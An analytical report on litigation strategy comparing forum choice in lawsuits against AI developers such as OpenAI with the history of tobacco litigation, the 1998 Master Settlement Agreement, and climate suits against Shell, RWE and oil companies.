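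Florida also had reason to think that a federal judge might refuse the order it wanted. In August 2025 a federal judge kept its case against Snapchat in federal court and on the same day refused a temporary injunction, because the state law behind the suit was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). A state judge must apply the same Constitution, so Florida's gain from being in state court is uncertain. New Mexico had more success after keeping its suit against Meta in state court, winning a $375 million penalty from a jury and then a $567 million order to pay for abating a public nuisance.

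In federal court, OpenAI would have had a judge with life tenure instead of an elected one, and some prospect of a transfer to California. Its attempt to move the case there also delayed Florida by about ten weeks, because a state court can't proceed while a case is in federal court. Federal law doesn't allow an appeal from a remand of this kind, and by the end of September Florida was back in Highlands County asking for an injunction (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)).

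### Many cases before one judge

When several people sue over the same product, the courts can put their cases before one judge. In November 2025, seven plaintiffs in California asked for one judge to hear eight suits alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had harmed or killed its users. Their lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts, and didn't want to do it eight times. They also feared contradictory rulings, since no chatbot-harm case had gone to trial and the judges would have little precedent to follow.

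The number of cases had grown by the time of the hearing. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties and recommended San Francisco as the site. Coordination covers the preparation of the cases and doesn't require a single trial.

OpenAI supported the request. The two plaintiffs who opposed it were Adam Raine's father, Matthew, whose family had sued first, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order set both back because it paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, and the Raines lost a head start of more than two months. OpenAI had already filed its own motion to pause proceedings, which the order made unnecessary.

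A developer may also favor coordination because it gives plaintiffs one chance, instead of up to twelve, to have a new theory of liability accepted. That makes a first defeat less likely, but the defeat would cover all twelve cases and so cost the developer more.

Defendants can still face a jury after the suits against them are coordinated. In November 2025, the judge in California's coordinated proceeding, which covers thousands of suits over social media and young people, ruled that juries would hear the first of them (Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025)). The ChatGPT cases have moved more slowly. In late 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

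The federal courts have a similar system, in which the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation can send cases from across the country to one judge for all pretrial proceedings. The panel granted 21 of the 32 requests it considered in 2025, according to the law firm Dechert, and that year it gathered the copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. It has no power over cases in state courts. The panel's *Panel Orders* (2026) for September lists five new requests, none of which concerned injuries attributed to ChatGPT.

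No procedure joins cases in the courts of different states. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October each filed separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Sharing saves them much of the work that formal coordination would have saved, and because the cases can't be joined, they keep eight chances of a favourable ruling.

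### What the terms of service can and cannot do

Developers try to choose the forum in advance. OpenAI's terms for American users, effective December 2024, bar class actions and require arbitration for most disputes, meaning a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge. New users have 30 days to opt out. Any remaining disputes go to the courts of San Francisco. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also name San Francisco but don't require arbitration.

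Clauses like these are an obstacle to an adult subscriber who thinks the company overcharged or misled them. They hinder the plaintiffs in the most important cases much less, because most of those plaintiffs never agreed to them. A novelist whose book went into the training data made no contract with the developer, and neither did someone shot by a ChatGPT user. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a government agency from suing the employer, and the same reasoning protects suits by attorneys general. Teenagers can usually cancel contracts they made as minors. When a user has died, the relatives' claim for their own loss belongs to them, and California courts have often refused to hold them to an arbitration agreement that only the user accepted.

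California also limits which rights users can sign away. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that barred a customer from seeking an injunction to protect the general public in any forum. Such a clause may therefore be less of an obstacle to a subscriber who wants a product changed for everyone than to one who only wants a refund.

Other companies can't count on a developer's terms to keep users' claims out of court. A federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, but dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

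### Suing in Europe

The European Union's main jurisdiction rules are in the Brussels I Regulation. A claimant can sue a company in the country where it has its seat. In a claim for wrongful harm, the claimant can also choose the country where the harm or the act that caused it occurred. The choice affects how much the claimant can recover. In *Shevill* (1995), a libel case against a French newspaper, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court at the publisher's seat could award damages for all the harm, but a court elsewhere could award them only for the harm in its own country. Consumers can sue a business in their home courts over a contract, even if they accepted a clause to the contrary when signing up.

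These rules mostly concern defendants based in the EU. OpenAI, Google and Meta serve European users through Irish companies, so for this purpose they are based in Ireland. The American parent companies, which train the models, fall largely under each country's own jurisdiction rules. In practice, claimants have not had to sue in Dublin or San Francisco. For example, the German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics and won in 2025.

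The Netherlands is an attractive place for large groups to sue. Since 2020, a Dutch law called the WAMCA has let a nonprofit foundation claim damages for everyone affected. Dutch residents are included unless they opt out, while people abroad must normally opt in. The foundation must show that it is representative and soundly run, and that the case is closely enough connected with the Netherlands. The rules are lighter for groups that pursue an ideal and don't ask for money, which suits strategic litigation. In December 2025 the Court of Justice allowed an Amsterdam court to hear a WAMCA case against Apple for all users of its Dutch app store, wherever in the country they lived. However, Dutch courts don't award punitive damages or use juries.

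The substantive law in the EU is about to become more favourable to plaintiffs. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. It also addresses the difficulty of proof that makes damages such a weak incentive in AI cases. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant can rely on a presumption by showing that it is likely. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's European representative can be liable instead.

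The new directive applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive unless the developer later modifies it substantially, and lawyers have long disputed whether the 1985 directive covers software. The new directive also provides only compensation, and only to individuals, so a campaigner who wants an injunction needs a different legal basis.

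Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and some may well be late. After the deadline for an earlier directive on collective actions passed at the end of 2022, the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for not fully writing it into national law. Delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party rights against another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user would have to rely on the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allowed.

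### Is forum shopping a problem?

Pamela Bookman, an American law professor, defends forum shopping in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* (2016). She argues that some victims would have no court at all if they couldn't use a distant one, and that a case in a receptive place can enforce standards that other countries have neglected or prompt them to reform. Mary Garvey Algero had argued in *In Defense of Forum Shopping* (1999) that lawyers who choose among the courts the law leaves open are doing their job. The argument that forum shopping lets different courts test ideas has some force for AI, where basic questions are open. In a federal court in Florida, OpenAI is defending three suits over the Florida State University shooting by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It seems better for several courts to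 consider that question than for the first one to settle it.

The best-known criticism is that courts may compete for plaintiffs, which Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly call *Forum Selling* (2016). Because plaintiffs choose the court, a judge who wants more cases, for prestige or to help local business, has to please them. Their main example is the Eastern District of Texas, a largely rural area whose judges were slow to dismiss patent claims or transfer them to other courts. By 2015, the district was receiving more than 40% of the country's patent suits.

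That example depended on a rule that let patent owners sue almost anywhere, until the Supreme Court tightened it in 2017. An injured user who wants to represent people nationwide against OpenAI is mostly limited to California and Delaware, where judges already have plenty of cases. A state attorney general can choose only among the counties of their own state. Developers choose forums too. Since 2024 the social network X has required its users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, although its headquarters is in another district.

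Samuel Issacharoff and Catherine Sharkey raise a harder problem in *Backdoor Federalization* (2006). When a state court rules against a product sold nationally, the benefits may go to plaintiffs in that state while customers everywhere bear much of the cost, though they had no say in choosing the judge or the law. Frontier models fit this description unusually well because a developer trains one model for most of the world. Oil companies made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in a climate case from Boulder, Colorado. But moving such cases to federal court would not solve the problem. If Cannon had kept Florida's suit in federal court, she would still have had to decide the state's claims under Florida law, and she could have issued an equally broad order. People who worry about one county governing AI for everyone should therefore care more about how far a court's order reaches than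 about which court hears the case.

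## What did the tobacco lawsuits change?

American smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, but by the mid-1990s the companies had not paid damages to any of them. More than 40 states sued between 1994 and 1998. The companies agreed to take down their billboards, publish internal documents and pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes, but these commitments applied only in the United States.

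### Four decades of losing

The biggest problem for smokers who sued was that they had chosen to smoke. Manufacturers at first argued that nobody could have known cigarettes caused cancer. After warning labels appeared on packs in 1966, they argued that the danger was common knowledge. In many states, a plaintiff who had knowingly accepted a danger could recover little or nothing, under a doctrine called "assumption of risk".

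The labels also helped the companies because the Supreme Court held in *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992) that the federal labelling law overrode claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. Rose Cipollone's family had won $400,000 from a jury in 1988, but they lost it on appeal and dropped the case after nine years. The companies also outspent nearly everyone who sued them.

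In 1994 a group of well-financed law firms filed a class action, *Castano*, on behalf of every nicotine-dependent person in the United States who had smoked the defendants' cigarettes since 1943. It sought compensation for addiction itself, on the theory that the companies had hidden how addictive nicotine was and manipulated its level. This was partly an answer to the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke, because someone who becomes addicted without warning has not chosen very freely.

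A federal judge in Louisiana let most of the class action go ahead, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court stopped it in *Castano v. American Tobacco Co* (1996). The appeals judges objected mainly that America has no single law of fraud or product liability. In some states a smoker who had assumed the risk lost outright, while in others the jury only reduced the damages. The trial judge had not worked out how a single trial could handle such differences. No addiction claim had gone to trial before, so the appeals judges could not tell whether the questions the smokers shared would take up much of each case. They also feared that the size of the class would force the companies to settle even a weak claim. They preferred to let many juries hear individual cases first, and suggested that experienced lawyers could learn to win them, although smokers had been losing such cases for forty years.

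The lawyers then brought smaller class actions, one state at a time. This removed the differences in law, but the smokers in each class had still started for different reasons and knew different things about the danger. Kearns reported in the *New York University Law Review* in 1999 that state and federal courts were refusing to certify these classes too. Florida's courts were an exception, and a jury there awarded the *Engle* class $145 billion in 2000. The state's supreme court later threw out the award and broke up the class, but let individual members rely on the jury's findings about the companies' conduct.

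The legal strategy that worked came from a Mississippi lawyer. In 1993, according to The New York Review of Books, the lawyer suggested to the state's attorney general, Michael Moore, that Mississippi sue for what it spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Moore filed the first such suit in May 1994, as ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* recounts. Because the state was claiming for its own loss rather than for a smoker's injury, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen the risk.

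The state still had to prove that wrongdoing by the companies had caused its costs. In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, the economists Viscusi and Hersch (2010) judge that the state's chances were poor. The companies could also argue that smokers who die early save the government money on pensions and nursing homes. Viscusi had estimated that these savings exceeded the costs by 32 cents a pack nationwide. Mississippi called the argument "ghoulish" and asked the judge to exclude it before the companies had made it. Alabama's lawyers took it more seriously and advised against suing. Alabama never sued, but it still took a share of the eventual settlement.

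### Choosing the courts

Moore hired Richard Scruggs, a friend from university, and other private lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings. They sued in a chancery court, which mostly handled divorces. One local judge would decide the case there, without jurors who might blame the smokers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pair from Pascagoula*, Scruggs also named some Mississippi distributors as defendants to keep the case out of federal court. This may have been only a precaution, since a state's own suit is already hard to move there. The companies settled in 1997, just before the trial, for $3.6 billion, which Viscusi and Hersch report was more than Mississippi had asked for.

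In 1994, before suing the tobacco companies, Florida rewrote its Medicaid statute with almost no debate in the legislature. The new law let the state sue in its own right and prove causation with statistics rather than patient by patient, and it barred defendants from blaming the smoker. Florida's supreme court upheld most of the statute in 1996, and the companies settled the following year for $11.3 billion.

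Florida rewrote the rules for a case it was about to bring, which no private plaintiff can do. When legislators in Maryland and Vermont sought similar changes, the Cato Institute's *Unless States End Liability Sweepstakes, Lawyers Will Loot Everyone* accused them of rigging the law. The timing of Florida's change gives that accusation some force.

Minnesota sued in state court in St Paul, together with the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota. Its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, treated the companies' documents as a goal in themselves. His lawyers obtained about 35 million pages, and the judge ordered the companies to hand over tens of thousands of documents they had withheld as confidential legal advice. The trial began in January 1998, and the companies settled in May, shortly before the jury was due to deliberate. They agreed to pay $6.6 billion and to open the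 documents to the public. Later plaintiffs could use evidence that would otherwise have taken them years of discovery to obtain.

People often explain the campaign with Scruggs's phrase "magic jurisdictions". He used it at an investors' conference in 2002, four years after the settlements, to describe places "where the judiciary is elected with verdict money" and trial lawyers know the judges, according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Court Intrigue for the King of Torts* (2007). *Now Open for Business* (Behrens and Silverman, 2005), a critical article on Mississippi's courts, applies it to a few counties there. Scruggs's guilty plea in a judicial bribery case, reported in Fortune's *Scruggs guilty plea* (2008), has made the phrase more notorious. The case concerned a later dispute over fees.

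The states won settlements without any of their cases reaching a verdict. Minnesota's case, which was tried before a jury in a large city, came closest. The states needed several courts to let a new legal theory get to trial, because each approaching trial gave the companies another reason to settle. The four states that settled separately (Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota) had the cases that were furthest along. A judge in Iowa dismissed that state's case, but by then the companies faced so many others that the dismissal did not help them much.

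### The 1998 settlement

In 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general agreed on a national deal that would have shielded the industry from class actions and punitive damages. Congress, which alone could grant that protection, dropped it and raised the amount the companies would have to pay, so they withdrew their support. They then accepted the terms they could get by contract. On 23 November 1998 the four largest manufacturers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. The table draws on the Idaho Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*.

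| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Money | Annual payments without end, starting at $4.5 billion in 2000 and reaching $9 billion from 2018, before adjustments |
| Advertising | No targeting of under-18s, cartoons, billboards, transit adverts or clothing with brand names |
| Promotion | No paid placement in films; free samples only in adult-only venues; one brand sponsorship a year |
| Documents | Public websites, at the companies' expense, until 2010 |
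| Politics | Industry research and lobbying bodies dissolved; no opposition to certain state laws against youth smoking |
| Claims given up | States' claims over past conduct, and their future claims for money over the use of cigarettes |

The states gave up their cities' and counties' claims as well as their own, but they could still seek injunctions against future misconduct. Individual smokers kept their right to sue, and after 1998 they began to win. Juries awarded some very large sums, including $28 billion to a single smoker, though the courts later reduced that award to a small fraction of the original.

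No court had ordered these terms, and probably none could have, since a judge in Mississippi had no power over billboards in Oregon. The companies accepted national terms because they wanted to end the states' suits everywhere. Viscusi and Hersch object that a few attorneys general and company lawyers secretly negotiated what amounted to a national tax and a set of regulations, without a vote in any legislature. Nobody in the negotiations represented smokers, who would pay most of the cost.

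The companies were expected to pay the fifty states a total of about $243 billion over 25 years. The yearly amount rises and falls with the number of cigarettes sold, so a state that persuades people to stop smoking loses income. The agreement also gave the states a reason to protect the companies' market share. If the companies that signed lost more than two percentage points of the market to other manufacturers, each further point could cut their payments by 3%. A state could avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that made manufacturers outside the agreement pay a similar amount per pack.

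Some states increased their stake by selling bonds backed by future payments, which raised $16 billion by 2005. In 2003 an Illinois judge ruled against Philip Morris in a $10 billion class action over "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states. The tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value, and California cancelled a sale. The states now had a financial interest in smokers' lawsuits failing. Their dependence was limited, since the payments made up less than 1% of revenue in every state but Mississippi in 2003, though the money mattered more to treasurers trying to close that year's deficit.

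The states could spend the money as they liked. Between 2000 and 2005 they spent 3.5% of it on tobacco control and used 23% to cover budget shortfalls. Kentucky used half of its share to help tobacco farmers.

### Prices and smoking

Cigarette prices rose almost immediately after the settlement. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, compared the years before the settlement with 1999–2002. A pack cost 73 cents more in 1999 than in 1998, an increase of about 30%, while the payments to the states cost the companies only about 40 cents a pack. Smokers got nine cents a pack back through extra discounts.

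A company that raised its price this much would normally lose customers to its rivals, but the major tobacco companies had all taken on the same cost at the same time. *Public policy and market competition*, an economic study of the companies' pricing, could not rule out collusion but did not show that it occurred.

Americans bought 452 billion domestically made cigarettes in 1998 and 408 billion in 1999, a drop of nearly 10%. Over the next three years sales fell by only about 1.5% a year. Consumption was already declining before the settlement, and *Trends in cigarette consumption across the United States, with projections to 2035* puts the average decline across the states since 1980 at 3.3% a year. So the settlement seems to have caused one large drop but not a lasting increase in the rate of decline.

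*The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) models people's decisions to smoke, using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. It estimates that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 5% among people aged 21 to 64, and by 13% among those aged 18 to 20 and those over 65. Higher prices caused most of the reduction, although other measures seem to have influenced younger smokers as well. The country had more than 45 million adult smokers, and 5% of them is over two million people, so a critic quoted in the ABA Journal was too harsh in calling the result "a complete and utter failure in every sense".

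Smoking fell faster among teenagers. In the national school survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* estimates that price increases over those years cut the odds of daily smoking among adolescents by 47%, and that better compliance with age limits by shops cut them by 21%. The 47% figure is rough because it assumes every extra two cents has the same effect, and it includes price increases from both the settlement and higher taxes.

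The settlement's effects are hard to separate from those of taxes because the lawsuits probably raised taxes too. Average state cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002. *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006) compared changes across states over time and found evidence that the litigation caused some of the increase. The lawsuits' effects therefore probably include the settlement's own price rise and some, but not all, of the later tax increases.

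Over a longer period, taxes raised cigarette prices more than the settlement did. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* reports that the price of a pack in Minnesota rose by 76 cents in the year after the state's settlement. By 2017, federal and state taxes had added another $3.87. The settlement thus accounts for about a sixth of the combined increase, ignoring inflation.

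Smoke-free laws spread later. *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* tracked a large sample of shops from 2001 to 2011, and the share in places that banned smoking in bars or restaurants rose from 1% to 46%. Vaping came later still. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote "Harm Reduction" Products?* reports that adult smoking fell by 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012 and by 0.6 points a year from 2013 to 2019. The faster decline, whatever its cause, began some fifteen years after the settlement.

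### Marketing and profits

The agreement required tobacco companies to take down their billboards by April 1999, five years after Mississippi sued. Spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to about $10 million in 2005, and advertising on buses and trains disappeared. These are the clearest changes in conduct from the litigation, because the agreement set a deadline for them and spending fell to almost nothing.

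The companies' total marketing budget nevertheless grew from $8 billion to $13 billion, after adjusting for inflation. Most of this paid for discounts, coupons and free packs, which partly offset the price rise that was keeping people from smoking. Spending on all other marketing fell from about $1.9 billion to $750 million. The agreement may explain less of that fall than it seems to, because Sloan and colleagues found that non-discount spending was already declining before 1998 and stayed close to that trend until 2001. Discounts still made up 93% of the industry's marketing in 2019, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*.

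Tobacco shareholders did well, with $100 invested at the start of 1999 growing to $162 by the end of 2002, compared with $112 in similar industries and $73 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Profits from American sales also recovered from their low point just before the settlement. The companies might have done better without the litigation, as Sloan and colleagues acknowledge, and the stock market was falling for other reasons. But the settlement did them no serious harm. The main commercial damage came from smokers switching to cheaper brands from manufacturers that had not originally signed it.

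The federal government's lawsuit took much longer to change anything. The Justice Department sued in 1999 under a racketeering law, and in 2006 a judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. After years of appeals over the wording, the corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

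### Beyond the United States

Foreign governments saw what the states had won and brought similar claims in American courts, but they lost. A federal panel sent many of the cases to one judge in Washington, and in 2001 the appeals court there rejected the claims of Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine. It held that the governments' losses were too remote, because the companies had injured smokers and the governments had lost money only as a result.

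American states had just settled claims based on much the same theory. The theory was no stronger in Mississippi's case, but the states had sued in their own courts, sometimes under statutes written for the purpose, and the companies settled before an appeals court could rule on most of the cases. The foreign governments had none of these advantages, and after 1998 the companies had less reason to settle.

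Governments that sued over cigarette smuggling also did badly in court. A federal appeals court dismissed Canada's case in 2001 because American courts don't normally enforce another country's tax laws. The European Community's case against R.J. Reynolds lasted until 2016, when the Supreme Court required proof of an injury inside the United States. Philip Morris had already made a deal with the Europeans in 2004, agreeing to pay about $1.25 billion and to track its cigarettes more closely. It did so after winning in the lower courts, so even a weak lawsuit can help bring a company to negotiate.

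The 1998 agreement covered marketing in the settling states, and its payments depended on cigarettes sold in the United States. Elsewhere, a company could still use billboards and cartoons wherever local law allowed them. Sloan and colleagues found that exports fell after 1998, partly because the companies were moving production overseas, although some people had expected them to export more to make up for lost American sales.

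Foreign cigarette sales grew for reasons other than the lawsuits. *New century* describes how the companies used trade liberalisation and the privatisation of state tobacco firms to enter poorer countries. *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* attributes their rising profits mainly to population growth, especially in Asia. In March 2008 Philip Morris's parent company spun off its foreign business as Philip Morris International, which sold about 870 billion cigarettes in roughly 160 countries that year, according to *Tobacco companies are booming despite an economic depression* (He and Yano, 2009). That was more than twice what all manufacturers sold in the United States in 2002. There is little evidence that the lawsuits pushed smoking abroad, but they also did little to stop its growth there.

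The documents had more influence abroad than the marketing rules did. In 2000 a World Health Organization inquiry used them to show how the companies had tried to undermine the organization's work on tobacco. Three years later its member countries adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that commits those that join to restrict or ban tobacco advertising. Health officials had wanted such a treaty since the mid-1990s, so the American suits were at most partly responsible for it. Still, the treaty is the most plausible way the suits changed the companies' conduct abroad, and it depended on governments passing their own laws.

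Canada copied the states' lawsuits more directly. British Columbia passed a statute, much like Florida's, that let the province sue for its health costs and prove them with statistics. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2005, and every other province eventually sued too. Smokers in Quebec brought two class actions in 1998 and won about C$15 billion in 2015. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the award in March 2019. Within weeks, the three main Canadian manufacturers, subsidiaries of British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Japan Tobacco, obtained protection from their creditors, which froze every claim against them. They kept selling cigarettes during the six years of negotiation that followed.

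In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion. More than C$24 billion goes to the provinces and territories, and about C$4 billion to the Quebec smokers, many of whom had died since the case began 27 years earlier. The companies pay part of the total at once and the rest over many years from their profits, so Canada's governments, like the American states, will receive their full share only if people keep buying cigarettes. The settlement doesn't include the new marketing limits or the binding targets for reducing smoking that health groups had asked for.

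## What has climate litigation changed?

Climate campaigners have sued in far more countries than the tobacco plaintiffs did, but they have won much less from companies. No court has yet made a large emitter pay for its contribution to global warming. One court ordered an oil company to cut its emissions, but an appeal court overturned the order about three and a half years later. Campaigners have done better in suits over advertising and suits against governments.

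Setzer and Higham (2026) count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986 in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, their annual review for the London School of Economics. They define cases broadly, including complaints to regulators, provided that climate science, policy or law is a material issue. The United States has the most cases, with 2,078, followed by Brazil with 354 and Australia with 193. More than three-quarters of all the cases date from 2015 or later. About 12% of those filed in 2025 opposed climate action.

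Since 2015, campaigners and others have brought 434 strategic suits pressing companies to do more about climate change, less than a sixth of all climate cases filed in that period. The table gives Setzer and Higham's minimum counts for three kinds of suit against companies and for suits over national climate policy.

| Aim of the suit | Filed 2015–2025 | Filed in 2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
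| Make a company change its whole business, for example by cutting emissions | 25 | 1 | No order in force |
| Make large emitters pay for climate harm | 43 | 6 | No damages so far |
| Stop or correct misleading climate claims, mostly by companies | 226 | 31 | Claimants won over 65% of the cases with a recorded outcome |
| Make a government strengthen or carry out its climate policy | 163 | 15 | 18 favourable rulings out of 49 in countries' highest courts |

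Suits of the first two kinds are at least getting further than they used to. Before 2020 only one had reached the stage where a court examines the evidence. Since then courts have made important preliminary rulings in 30 and let half of those go ahead.

### Shell and the order to cut emissions

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell in The Hague in 2019. It relied on a general rule of Dutch tort law that people and companies must take proper care not to harm others. In May 2021 the district court ordered Shell to cut its worldwide emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030. The order also covered emissions from Shell's suppliers and customers, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those. Such emissions, mostly from customers burning the fuel, typically make up 70% to 90% of the total from oil products. The order applied at once, even though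 Shell appealed.

In November 2024, the appeal court overturned the order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. The judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but they did not set a percentage. Shell already planned to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016, so the judges saw no threat that it would breach its duty on those emissions. For customers' emissions, they found no scientific agreement on how much any one company should cut. The 45% figure was a global average, and a company that sold gas to replace coal might increase its own emissions while reducing global emissions.

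The judges also doubted that the order would reduce emissions. Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, so it could comply by reselling less, and those producers would find another seller. This is a harder problem for campaigners than the missing percentage, because better climate science would not solve it.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts the expected judgment between April and September 2027. By then the case will be eight years old, and Shell would have about three years left to meet a 2030 target.

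Milieudefensie filed a second suit in April 2026 over Shell's investments in new oil and gas fields. The appeal judges had said that such investments might conflict with Shell's duty, but they did not have to decide the point. A court can check whether a company has opened a new field far more easily than it can determine the right percentage cut in the emissions of the company's customers. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes a wider shift among climate claimants towards demanding specific conduct.

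### What Shell did in the meantime

In October 2021, five months after the order, Shell adopted a target of halving its operational emissions. This is the most plausible sign that the order changed Shell's plans, though investors were also pressing it for climate commitments. The appeal judges later treated the target as a reason not to order a cut.

Shell also sold its oil fields in the Permian Basin, in Texas, to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion in 2021. The sale removed their emissions from Shell's accounts, but the wells kept producing. In 2023, with the order still in force, Shell dropped a plan to let its oil output decline each year. In 2024 it weakened its 2030 target for emissions per unit of energy sold and abandoned its 2035 target. By 2025 it was telling shareholders that it would increase gas production and not cut oil production, according to Business & Human Rights Resource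 Centre's *Netherlands* (2026).

In November 2021 Shell announced that it would move its headquarters and tax residence from The Hague to London, and it soon dropped "Royal Dutch" from its name. The climate order may have made leaving more attractive, but there is little evidence for the suspicion that Shell moved mainly to escape the Dutch courts. Shell was already registered in England and said it wanted a simpler share structure. The move also took its dividends outside a 15% Dutch tax. Unilever, which faced no climate order, had moved its legal base from the Netherlands to Britain a year earlier. The case against Shell continued in The Hague after the move.

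### A Peruvian farmer against a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake swollen by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, under a German law that lets owners act against interference with their property. RWE had no power stations in Peru, but researchers had estimated that it was responsible for 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse-gas emissions. Lliuya asked the company to pay about €17,000, the same percentage of the cost of protecting the city from a flood.

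In May 2025 the appeal court in Hamm accepted the principle that a large emitter can be responsible for a threat to someone's property on another continent, even if the authorities permitted its emissions and many other companies contributed to the harm. But Lliuya lost because the court found that the threat to his own house was not serious enough. The court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. Because the claim failed on this point, the court never had to decide how much of the danger came from RWE's emissions.

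Even if Lliuya had won, he would have recovered less than half a percent of the cost of the flood defences. To collect the rest on the same legal theory, he would have had to sue many other emitters, mostly in other countries. A company can easily afford to lose one such case, but the potential cost grows with the number of people who could bring the same claim.

Later claimants have tried to avoid Lliuya's problem by suing over harm that has already happened. Farmers from Sindh in Pakistan are suing RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials in Germany over the 2022 floods. In London, more than 100 Filipinos are suing Shell over a typhoon in December 2021. Instead of predicting a disaster, these claimants have to show that climate change made a particular one worse. Setzer and Higham report that courts are seeing better evidence on such links.

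### The American suits over deception

In the United States, state, tribal and local governments have filed suits alleging that oil companies concealed what they knew about climate change and owe money for the damage. More than 30 such cases are pending, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026). Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026) reports that governments began filing them nine years ago and that none has reached trial.

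The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in state court in 2018. The companies moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back the next year. Exxon could appeal that decision because it argued that it had acted for the federal government when it drilled on federal offshore leases. Federal law allows an appeal when a defendant makes that argument, even if the argument fails. OpenAI could not appeal when a federal judge sent its Florida case back to state court. According to the Climate Litigation Database's records in *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the dispute over which court should hear the Boulder case lasted until April 2023.

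In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled five to two that federal law did not block Boulder's claims. It gave no opinion on whether they would succeed. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by mid-November.

The companies' broadest argument is that the structure of the Constitution leaves emissions that cross borders to federal law alone. On this view, Colorado can't apply its own law to those emissions even if they cause harm in Colorado. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports the companies' lawyer's warning that some 90,000 local governments could otherwise make energy policy by asking juries for enormous damages. Several justices were unconvinced. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Justice Kagan asked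 what text and precedent supported this rule. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that people can often sue in their own state over harm that began in another.

The second argument is that the Clean Air Act, which puts the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of regulating air pollution, overrides the state claims. The Colorado court had answered that Boulder was suing over the production and sale of fuel, which the act doesn't regulate. Justice Kavanaugh seemed to side with the companies, citing a "wall of precedent" that treats interstate pollution as a federal matter. Kagan compared the case to the tobacco and opioid suits, but even she suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to depend on excessive emissions.

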